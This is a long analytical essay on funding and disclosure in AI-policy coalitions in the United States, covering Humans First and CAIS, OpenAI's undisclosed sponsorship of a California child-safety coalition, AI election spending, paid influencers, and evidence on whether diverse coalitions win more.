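The charge has more force if Kremer's main aim is to help Trump. The White House wants to build data centres quickly and keep regulation light, and Humans First has campaigned against both. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), a source familiar with the administration said that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". Kremer answers that Trump can be persuaded. When he signed a weaker order on AI oversight than her allies had wanted, she called it a win. Supporters of a politician often campaign to change his mind, as the Tea Party did with Republicans in Congress, and they don't usually need a secret sponsor.

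### Who captured whom?

CAIS is the obvious suspect, because it founded the group and the May letter contained a demand for the kind of rule that safety organisations have long wanted. Schachtel thinks the changes in April were cosmetic. An authentic movement couldn't have switched ideologies like that, he argues, but a seller can always "change the wrapper on a product."

However, if CAIS was trying to control the group, it had little success. It had set out to build a nonpartisan movement about AI safety. Within four months of CAIS incorporating it, the conservative wing had the name, the website and the public attention, while the left wing had only advertised for an executive director. The group is now best known for opposing data centres, an issue on which many local people are more concerned about water, noise and electricity bills than about losing control of AI.

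Allen never accepted that AI would bring collective ruin. He thought the warnings of the "doomers" were exaggerated, but also compelling enough to build a social movement on. He was therefore using the safety advocates' message while they were using his audience. Steinhauser was equally frank that he recommended Kremer because she inspires people to act and knows how to deal with the media, which are reasons for hiring an organiser and have little to do with her views on AI.

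The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, called all this "coalition-building, not deceit". That seems mostly right, although the magazine then described the May letter as a plea to slow data-centre construction while quoting a sentence about vetting AI models, which is a different demand. In a preview copy of its data-centre page, Humans First even rejects a national moratorium on building them and defends only each community's right to fight for itself. Some of the protesters in Kenilworth wanted to stop data centres altogether. A politician who promised them a moratorium in the group's name would be capturing the group, even if everyone at the rally approved.

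CAIS still has one possible means of control, the loan, because a lender that can demand repayment at any time has some power over a group with little money of its own. There is no public evidence that CAIS has used this power.

### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group led by Aiden Buzzetti, made the largest version of the funding charge in late April 2026. The summary of its paper *The $43 Billion Machine* says effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have deployed $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion. It lists CAIS and FLI among the "front groups" that it says hide what the donors want. The group also says the network hired half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover".

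About 86% of the $43 billion is pledged money that nobody has spent. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned roughly 1.8% of the company. At Anthropic's valuation at the time, each pledge would be worth about $5.4 billion, for a total of $37.8 billion. These are future donations, so they could not have paid for a town hall in March, and their estimated total depends on Forbes's estimate of the co-founders' stakes.

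The $5.9 billion total is better supported, but most of the money isn't political. By the Bull Moose Project's own figures, $3.9 billion is grants from Coefficient Giving and $611 million, about a tenth of the total, is political donations. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a major force in global public health and animal welfare and puts its giving to date at $7 billion, so the Bull Moose Project may have undercounted. According to The Next Web, about half of the $2 billion Coefficient plans to give in 2026 will go to global health charities, though Coefficient called that a one-off surge.

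The press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, dropped these distinctions. In it, Buzzetti says the groups spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", but that total includes money for treating malaria, which is not a left-wing cause. The release also says 99.8% of political donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees went to Democrats, whereas the summary applies the same percentage to the whole network's $611 million. At least one of these claims is probably wrong.

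A Republican could still reasonably object to the donors' politics. The report counts $135 million in political donations from Moskovitz, all to Democrats. But the Bull Moose Project would have to trace some of this money to Humans First to show that it steers the group, and the only documented link is a loan of unknown size from CAIS.

### Who backs the critics?

Several of the people making the charge have undisclosed or interested backers themselves. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. LittleSis' *Conservative Partnership Institute* includes a description of the institute as an incubator for right-wing advocacy groups, so the Bull Moose Project may have a history similar to that of Humans First.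 In the Bull Moose Project's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026), Buzzetti thanked "the supporters who made this expansion possible" without naming them.

The same update also applauds a Texas law regulating app stores and an antitrust bill that the largest technology companies have opposed, which suggests that his group doesn't simply speak for the technology industry.

Schachtel has a more direct interest. By the summer he was a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which promotes Trump's AI agenda, claims to have $100 million and has Sacks's endorsement. Its head, the former White House aide Taylor Budowich, does not plan to name its donors, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. The law doesn't require the group to name them. After nearly three months, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found a YouTube video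 with 15 views but no spending by the group. Nothing shows that the group paid for Schachtel's article about Humans First.

Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a French officer at the storming of the Bastille, runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. That political committee's backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Leamer replied to questions by attacking Transformer's own funding, listing the effective altruist organisations that had supported or employed its staff.

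Both sides have a point. A speaker's financial ties are a good reason to check a claim against documents, but they don't determine whether it is true. Logan Dobson of the consultancy Targeted Victory appears to have been wrong when he claimed that photographs of Humans First's protesters were AI-generated. Schachtel was right that CAIS employees founded the group, and his employer's identity has no bearing on whose names are on the incorporation papers.

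### Moscow and the nuclear freeze

In 1982, American conservatives made a similar charge against a much larger movement, the nuclear freeze campaign, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign grew out of a short text by the defence analyst Randall Forsberg in 1980, and it attracted church leaders, doctors, unions and many Republicans. In June 1982, perhaps a million people marched in New York against the arms race.

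That October, President Ronald Reagan told a group of veterans that some people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the sincere and honest supporters of a freeze. In November he said foreign agents had helped start the movement and keep it going. One of his sources was a *Reader's Digest* article by John Barron, who argued that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was behind much of the campaign.

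In July, the House intelligence committee had questioned CIA and FBI officials about Soviet influence operations. When the committee released their testimony in December, its Democratic chairman, Edward Boland, said it contained no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the freeze movement. The FBI reached a similar conclusion in a report made public in March 1983. The bureau found that Moscow had tried to influence the movement, partly through the Communist Party USA and the US Peace Council, which had close ties to a Soviet-backed organisation. But it did not believe that the Soviets had gained a dominant role in the movement or directly controlled it.

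Reagan was therefore right that Moscow liked the freeze and worked to promote it, but wrong to infer that Moscow was running the campaign. Millions of Americans had their own reasons not to want a nuclear war, and those reasons remained genuine even though the KGB found them useful.

In one respect, the critics of Humans First have a stronger case than Reagan had against the nuclear freeze campaign. CAIS employees founded Humans First and CAIS lent it money, whereas the Soviet Union didn't found the freeze campaign. But the KGB hid its aim of weakening the United States from the people it courted, while CAIS has said publicly since 2023 that it wants governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Conservatives who signed the letter may dislike learning that CAIS was involved, but its involvement doesn't reveal a secret plan that contradicts what they signed.

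The charge of foreign control has also come back, with China in place of the Soviet Union. On Fox News and Fox Business, the investor Kevin O'Leary called local opponents of his data-centre project in Utah "proxies for the Chinese government". Fox later apologised and said it knew of no evidence that Chinese interests funded or directed the activists, in a statement Berger reproduces in *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers*. O'Leary had relied on a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute. According to *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, the institute cited Chinese state media stories about protests and rising energy costs, which many American outlets had covered too. Chinese state media are evidently interested in these disputes, but that can't explain why people in Utah began to oppose the project.

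### What would count as proof?

To prove deliberate concealment, a critic would need a false answer to a direct question, or a message in which the founders agreed to hide CAIS's involvement. The loan agreement would be more useful than either, because it would show how much CAIS lent, when CAIS can demand repayment, and whether it gained any say over the group's staff or policies. Humans First could publish the agreement now, and if the terms are ordinary, that would defend Kremer better than repeating that she is not for sale.

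Only the signers can show whether they were misinformed. A reporter could send each of the sixty-odd people on the May letter a short account of how Humans First began and ask whether they would sign again. Anyone who said no would have a real grievance. Spaziani and Allen have in effect answered already, but the pastors, who make up a large part of the list, haven't.

To show that people worked against their own aims, critics would need evidence of what those people wanted before anyone recruited them and of what their campaign produced. Bannon's long record is consistent with the letter. For the liberals in the New York church hall, the evidence would be adults handing over their identity documents to use a chatbot under a law like the one proposed in Florida. That bill passed the state senate, but the speaker of the Florida House refused to give it a vote.

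## What happens when the money behind a coalition is hidden?

Humans First admitted to its loan when reporters asked. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups in California to endorse a campaign without making clear that OpenAI was paying for it. Some agreed before finding out, and their reactions give some idea of how much the missing information mattered.

### Two ballot measures become one

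Companion chatbots can sustain something like a relationship with a user. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep children away from any that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual talk. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, had co-sponsored the bill. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom signed a milder bill that required a protocol for suicidal users and a reminder every three hours that the chatbot was not human.

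Common Sense then proposed a ballot initiative similar to the vetoed bill. In December, OpenAI responded with its own initiative, which largely repeated the law Newsom had just signed. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win, as CalMatters (2026) explained, so voters could have approved both and ended up with only OpenAI's. OpenAI's measure, which critics called manipulative, would have changed little by itself, so its main practical effect would have been to defeat Common Sense's.

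The two sides merged their efforts on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) named OpenAI in the headline of its announcement and said it had written the new measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure would have required companies to distinguish children from adults, submit to independent audits and give parents controls. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and stopped chatbots from simulating romance with them. The measure left out two parts of Common Sense's original proposal, a ban on smartphones in schools and a ban on minors using any chatbot capable of erotic talk.

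Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was essential to OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate". His explanation clearly shows why, in Yandle's terms, a bootlegger wants a Baptist. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

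The day before the announcement, three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee to promote the measure, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation that Zukas (2026) retells in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*. Zukas's employer also has an interest in the subject, because it sells VPNs, which some people use to get around age checks. A state filing supports his account of who was behind the committee. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company's lawyer Ann O'Leary signed under penalty of perjury on 22 January, lists the committee under a name that begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI".

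### The groups that knew

Groups that knew OpenAI was involved quickly opposed the measure. On 4 February, technology-accountability, child-safety and civil-society organisations wrote to the chairs of four state legislative committees, in a letter published by Common Cause (2026). They argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections, and that it defined harm so narrowly that it might not cover a child's emotional distress after using a companion chatbot.

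LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports two further complaints from John Bennett, whose organisation helped circulate the letter. He objected that Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense, had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been lobbying alongside him. He also said that if voters passed the measure, the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to change it, so a weak rule might stay in force as the technology changed. Common Sense didn't answer these complaints directly, but said the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it.

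After Common Sense met its critics that month, the partners put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature. In March, another group of organisations wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue. The signers argued that OpenAI should not write the rules, because at least seven families had already sued it over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations and, by its own count, more than a million people a week discussed suicide with ChatGPT.

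That argument may or may not be fair to OpenAI, but only people who know that OpenAI is involved can make it. The groups receiving the coalition's emails did not know.

### What the emails left out

Zukas reports that emails sent in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. In March, the committee's public affairs firms stopped asking for help with a ballot measure and instead asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety", and the fine print no longer appeared. When the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI, its only funder.

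The membership page listed 14 organisations. Two resigned after learning about OpenAI's role, and another first heard of it when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader, whom the Standard didn't name, described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but didn't accuse anyone of outright lying.

Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, found out that OpenAI was funding the coalition before he had agreed to anything, and declined to join. He wanted parents, advocates and public health professionals to decide how to regulate AI, and didn't want OpenAI to "write their own rules" for dealing with children, according to Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. The funder's identity mattered most to people like Golin, who objected to OpenAI writing the rules and would not have been won over by better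 wording.

We don't know whether the other 11 of the 14 members felt the same way. Some may have known about OpenAI all along or not have cared, so we can't say that OpenAI tricked all of them. Wilkins's headline that OpenAI was secretly funding the nonprofits' work is also an overstatement, because OpenAI was funding the coalition that asked for their endorsements.

The emails also named the offices of certain Assembly members as collaborators, a problem that has received less attention. Those members told the Standard that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill, and one office didn't know who belonged to the coalition. A small charity might reasonably have taken a legislator's involvement as a sign that somebody had already checked the campaign.

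Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, said the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing". "Front group" is also a fair description, though OpenAI had disclosed its role to the state while not telling the people it was recruiting.

Zukas and Gizmodo suggest a more specific motive. The coalition wanted age checks, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also chairs World, a company whose products include age verification. The conflict of interest is real, but it is weak evidence about why OpenAI backed the measure. Common Sense, which wrote the measure, had separately supported an age-verification mandate, and several of OpenAI's critics later supported a bill with similar checks. OpenAI had a more obvious interest in limiting lawsuits.

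### How OpenAI answered, and what became law

OpenAI didn't respond when Gizmodo asked about its involvement. Its fullest later statement on the policy is a letter to Newsom dated 28 August. In it, OpenAI (2026) strongly supported a new chatbot bill, SB 1119, and cited its own "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". The letter links to Common Sense's January announcement but doesn't mention the coalition or its emails.

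SB 1119 helps in judging what the concealment achieved. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for a July hearing, says the bill built on the framework in the abandoned ballot measure. But the July version let children who suffered actual harm sue for damages, including punitive damages, and it counted severe psychological harm as actual harm. It also limited a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the settings. Common Sense and Bennett's organisation supported the bill. The list of supporters did not include OpenAI or the coalition.

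When OpenAI sent its letter in late August, the bill was on its way to the governor, and supporting it had fewer downsides for the company than it would have had in the spring. The letter lists seven kinds of provision that OpenAI liked, including audits and parental controls, but omits the lawsuits. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that chatbot companies could face legal liability if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm.

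OpenAI got a law with much of the framework it had promoted, but it probably didn't need a disguised coalition to do so. Groups that had fought the ballot measure accepted age checks and audits once legislators wrote the text in public and gave families a way to sue.

### Why the legal disclosure failed

At least three listed members didn't know about OpenAI's sponsorship, even though it had been on file with the state since January and newspapers had covered the company's deal with Common Sense. Anyone who searched for the measure's name would have found the company within minutes.

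One reason is that campaign filings mostly serve reporters, opponents and officials, who have a reason to look them up. The director of a small nonprofit who is deciding whether to endorse a measure instead reads the email asking for the endorsement. The February email named Common Sense, a respected children's charity, as the group behind the measure. This was partly true, since Common Sense had written it. If the email had named nobody, more people might have asked who was behind the measure.

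The disclosure was also tied to ballot-measure campaigning. The law required a notice on the committee's flyer while it was promoting a measure. When its consultants asked for endorsements of principles instead, they probably concluded that the requirement no longer applied, although who was paying and what the company hoped to get from the legislature had not changed.

The principles themselves gave people little reason to investigate. The Standard found them vague but fairly uncontroversial, and their text did not contain Golin's reason for refusing.

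Leaving the checking to the people who receive the request is also inefficient. Suppose a charity gets 50 endorsement requests a year, one of which has a hidden sponsor, and tracing the money behind each request takes an hour. The charity would need 50 hours to check them all, while the sponsor could disclose its role in one sentence. Most charities will sensibly skip the search, and a sponsor who wants to stay unnoticed can count on that.

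Some news coverage would not have helped either. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. A viewer would have pictured a company helping an existing group of parents and teachers.

### A known funder and a concealed one

Common Sense dealt with the same company over the same measure, but nobody deceived it. Steyer knew that OpenAI had opposed his bill and filed a rival initiative, so he could ask for something in return for his organisation's name. He got audits, age checks and limits on advertising. Bennett thought Steyer had started from too weak a position, since advocates usually ask for more than they expect to get and then negotiate down. Bennett may well be right, but he could make that criticism only because the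 deal was public.

The groups that joined without knowing OpenAI was involved got nothing in return for lending their names. They had bargaining power over OpenAI, but they couldn't use it while they thought they were talking to other campaigners. A group that had known might have offered to sign if OpenAI accepted a right to sue. This loss is easy to overlook because it affects even members who agree with the whole text.

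Common Sense Media still takes money from AI companies. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which sets standards and tests products, lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders. Common Sense Media says the institute is solely responsible for its own standards and research. Disclosing the funders doesn't prove this, but it helps outsiders check, for example by comparing whether the institute is gentler on ChatGPT and Claude than on similar products from companies that gave nothing. If the funders were secret, outsiders wouldn't know which ratings to compare.

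### Who pays for the AI election campaigns?

The groups spending money on elections are harder to rank, because some disclose their donors but leave other important things unclear. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It funds three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertisements but must disclose who funds it. If the funder is a nonprofit like Public First Action, the super PAC discloses the nonprofit's name and the original donors stay anonymous.

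Public First Action's only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. The group had also sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, so that money must have come from someone else, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, but the group declined to say who. Anthropic's condition is also weaker than it seems, because its $20 million can pay for staff and polling and free up other donors' money for elections.

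The names of the six people who gave directly to the super PACs are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard", and Transformer confirms that it is. But Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, and it would have little sympathy for an AI company that refused to disclose something because its competitors also kept it secret.

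Its main opponent, Leading the Future, is more open. That super PAC, which favours light regulation and raised more than $100 million in its first months, names all its donors, including Andreessen's firm, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna. The list still has some oddities, such as the $100,000 that Perplexity, an AI company barred from election spending as a government contractor, gave through a separate entity called Perplex AI.

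It is harder to tell whom Brockman represents. He gave $25 million, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies. OpenAI says that he and his wife gave in a personal capacity, that it does not direct Leading the Future, and that no outside political group speaks for it. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, told an OpenAI employee that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Lehane helped set up the group but says he is no longer involved in running it.

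OpenAI may be telling the truth about its own accounts and still benefit from this confusion. It can disown an unpopular advertisement while legislators still assume that opposing the super PAC means opposing OpenAI. The list of donors is accurate, but it doesn't show OpenAI's position on a bill. To learn that, a legislator would have to ask the company for a written answer.

Build American AI, the advocacy group affiliated with Leading the Future, doesn't name its donors. In June its director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI denied being one. Perhaps Leamer meant Brockman and didn't distinguish him from the company.

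### Paid influencers

Both sides of the AI debate also pay social media influencers. Marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. This became public because one agency made the offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, and she wrote about it for *Wired* in May 2026. Viewers who saw a video labeled as a paid advertisement would know that the speaker had been paid, and perhaps that Build American AI had paid, but not who funded Build American AI.

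Obsolete also reports that Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posted violent images and rhetoric in the voice of someone terrified of AI. If the connection is as they describe, the second account was worse than an undisclosed advertisement, because it made Build American AI's opponents look dangerous. A coalition can't prevent this by vetting its members, because an impersonator doesn't need to join.

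AI safety groups have mostly paid for attention more openly. Videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that the group sponsored got 1.8 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

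Sponsorship doesn't seem to have changed Green's mind. He told the newspaper he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", which ControlAI would not have wanted him to say. His viewers can hear both the sponsor's view and his, and can tell them apart.

The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley is a more doubtful case. It supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they publish must be about AI's effects on society. They can choose a topic such as jobs, and they don't have to predict a catastrophe. But when a book reviewer starts talking mostly about AI, her followers will assume she has become interested in the subject. To judge whether she has, they need to know about the 60% rule as well as the fellowship's name.

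### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had itself demanded to know who was funding its critics. In 2025, it subpoenaed several small groups that opposed its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. They included Encode, which works on AI policy, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). OpenAI suspected that competitors were paying the groups, which denied any ties to Meta or to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI.

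O'Leary defended the subpoenas by saying the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether their backers owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, answered that her group respected OpenAI, wanted its mission to succeed, and was involved only to make sure powerful technology was developed openly and responsibly.

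The suspicion was plausible. A rival that secretly funded a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring would be doing roughly what OpenAI later did to the child-safety groups, and people who joined the campaign would be entitled to know. But there is no public sign that the subpoenas turned up money from Musk or Meta. In one case, OpenAI saw a link to Musk because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the name came from the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

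A subpoena also takes up a small group's time and leaves it with legal fees, even when it uncovers nothing, so it can discourage critics whose funding is ordinary. Advocacy groups therefore have a good reason to publish their donor lists before anyone demands them, and companies have a good reason to ask politely before going to court.

O'Leary's question was still a sensible one to ask of any campaign. A few months later, she signed the form that named OpenAI as sponsor of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. The same question applied to that coalition, but the groups that received its emails did not know to ask her.

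## Do broader coalitions win more?

Organisers put up with awkward partners because they expect a broad coalition to have more influence than a narrow one. The best-known American victory for left–right opposition to the AI industry came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote is weaker evidence that breadth helps than the margin makes it seem.

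### The state-law moratorium

House Republicans had added the moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill, which carried much of President Trump's domestic agenda. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI and automated decision-making for ten years. According to *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, it would have halted more than 1,000 pending state bills. Nearly 100 existing state laws were also at stake, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

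Few people noticed the moratorium at first. The House passed the bill by a single vote, and Woolf reports that opposition picked up only afterward. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no.

A budget bill of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Its provisions must concern the budget, so the Senate version tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the measure, and it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

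The opponents included union leaders and Senators Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey on the left, and Steve Bannon, Greene and religious conservatives on the right. Lawmakers from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

In Woolf's account, these people mostly campaigned separately, which Smith and Yandle would call the noncooperative form. The Texas state senator Angela Paxton wrote an open letter about protecting children. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas wrote another for the Republican governors, who endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" and objected only to losing their own powers. Bannon and others complained directly to the office of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. The clearest cooperation was among the senators.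 Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, offered the amendment that removed the moratorium, and Markey and the Republican Susan Collins joined them.

### Why 99 votes?

The opponents needed far fewer than 99 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans were enough for a majority. Woolf describes Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, and Blackburn was the fourth. After that, other senators could gain little by defending a provision that was going to be removed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it.

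Several explanations for why a handful of Republicans opposed the moratorium have nothing to do with a coalition. Some thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and some disliked the risk to popular internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Governors and attorneys general could resent losing power to Washington without ever having met a union leader. Senators also wanted to pass the budget bill before the 4 July holiday, which gave them a reason to drop anything that slowed it down.

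The vote might have gone differently if a compromise had held. Blackburn had agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, then abandoned the deal. Woolf reports that it failed after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office, which is the best evidence that outside campaigners changed the result. But she also faced pressure from Democrats. Cantwell called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn had also worried about children's safety and privacy from the start, and only she could say how much each of these influenced her.

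Removing the moratorium probably required opposition from both parties, since neither the Democrats nor the Republican rebels had enough votes on their own. Left-wing and right-wing campaigners probably didn't need to form an alliance to achieve this. Bannon could have called Blackburn's office without ever speaking to a trade unionist, and the Democrats who voted with the unions already expected the unions' opposition.

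The campaigners also had the easier task, because the states' laws would stay in force if Congress did nothing. A coalition trying to prohibit superintelligence would have to get a bill through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents could stop it at any of these stages.

### The executive order

The administration soon tried an executive order instead. Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws the department considered too burdensome, and to make states with those laws ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money. The Senate's version of the moratorium had used broadband money in much the same way.

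An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states kept what they had won in July, though they now had to consider the cost of lawsuits and lost grants. In the order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules but leave child-safety laws alone. Paxton's argument about children had evidently become hard to ignore, even for people who wanted to override the states. California then enacted its chatbot law in September 2026.

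So the opponents won a partial victory without much of a coalition. One vote can't show whether broad coalitions usually do better, but political scientists have studied that question across thousands of other cases.

### Which bills get a hearing?

Most bills in Congress die in committee. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017) examines 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 to see which ones a committee marked up (debated and amended) or sent to the full chamber. Lorenz published a version of the analysis in the *Journal of Politics* in 2020.

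He measured diversity using data from the nonprofit MapLight, which had recorded the organisations supporting or opposing each bill and labelled each organisation using a standard list of 430 industries and causes. A bill's score was the number of different interests supporting it minus the number opposing it. Three drug companies counted as one interest, while an insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group counted as three.

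Bills with more diverse support were more likely to receive committee action. A difference of about 18 interests, from one standard deviation below the average score to one above it, went with an increase of about nine percentage points in that likelihood. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side made no reliable difference.

Large but uniform coalitions did slightly worse. Lorenz's estimates imply that when a bill's supporters already outnumber its opponents, adding a supporter from an interest already on the list lowers the odds of committee action by about 1%, while adding one from a new interest raises them by about 2%. On these figures, the Pro-Human AI Declaration gained more from its first church and first union than it would from another dozen small technology businesses.

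Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have time for only a few bills and don't want to spend it on one that will fail later. Support from many industries and causes suggests to them that a bill can appeal to legislators from many districts. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, he illustrates this with two Republican bills from Trump's first term. The opponents of the 2017 tax cuts outnumbered the supporters but represented fewer kinds of interest, and the bill passed. The opponents of the Republican health care bill were much more diverse than its supporters, and that bill failed. Both outcomes fit his theory, but two examples chosen after the votes are weak evidence for it.

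The benefit of diverse support was clearest for majority-party bills when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, because a bill then has to satisfy a wider range of people. When one party controlled both, Lorenz found no clear benefit, though he had only 789 such bills and the estimate was imprecise. Among the 140 of these that came from the minority party, diverse support was associated with a lower chance of committee action, but Lorenz warns against relying on so small a group.

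Sanders and Casar's bill was in that unpromising category in 2026. Government will be divided from January 2027, when Democrats take over the House under a Republican president. A House Democrat who then introduces a narrower AI bill, with support from unions and churches, will be working under the conditions in which Lorenz found diversity helped most. But Lorenz studied only the committee stage, and the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

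A newer study found a larger difference. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, examined 1,914 California Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 on matters affected by climate change, such as water, energy and farming. They counted letters of support and sorted the writers into 44 types, such as environmental citizen groups and agricultural businesses. As the index of supporter diversity rose from 0 to 7, a bill's predicted chance of passing committee rose from 52% to 84%.

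The index behind this apparently enormous benefit combines the number of supporters who don't regularly lobby (*S*) with the effective number of types among the letter writers (*N*). Its formula is √(*S* + 1) × ln(*N* + 1). *N* is 1 divided by the sum of the types' squared shares of the letters. If one type writes six of ten letters and four others write one each, *N* is 1/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 2.5, although five types took part.

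A bill can therefore score about 7 with 51 supporters and an effective number of only 1.6, or with 23 supporters and an effective number of 3.2. A score of 0 means nobody wrote in support, so much of the rise from 52% to 84% may reflect the difference between bills that somebody wanted and bills that nobody cared about. When Cohen and colleagues separated diversity from the number of letters, the predicted chance of success rose from 40% to over 99%. That rise is too large to be a believable effect of adding different kinds of supporter. The study is decent evidence that diverse support and success go together, but a poor guide to how much a coalition would gain by recruiting one more kind of member.

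### Diverse organisations or opposing parties?

None of these measures counts Democrats and Republicans. A coalition of unions, churches and businesses could score highly even if all its members voted the same way, so the studies don't show that having both Sanders and Bannon helps.

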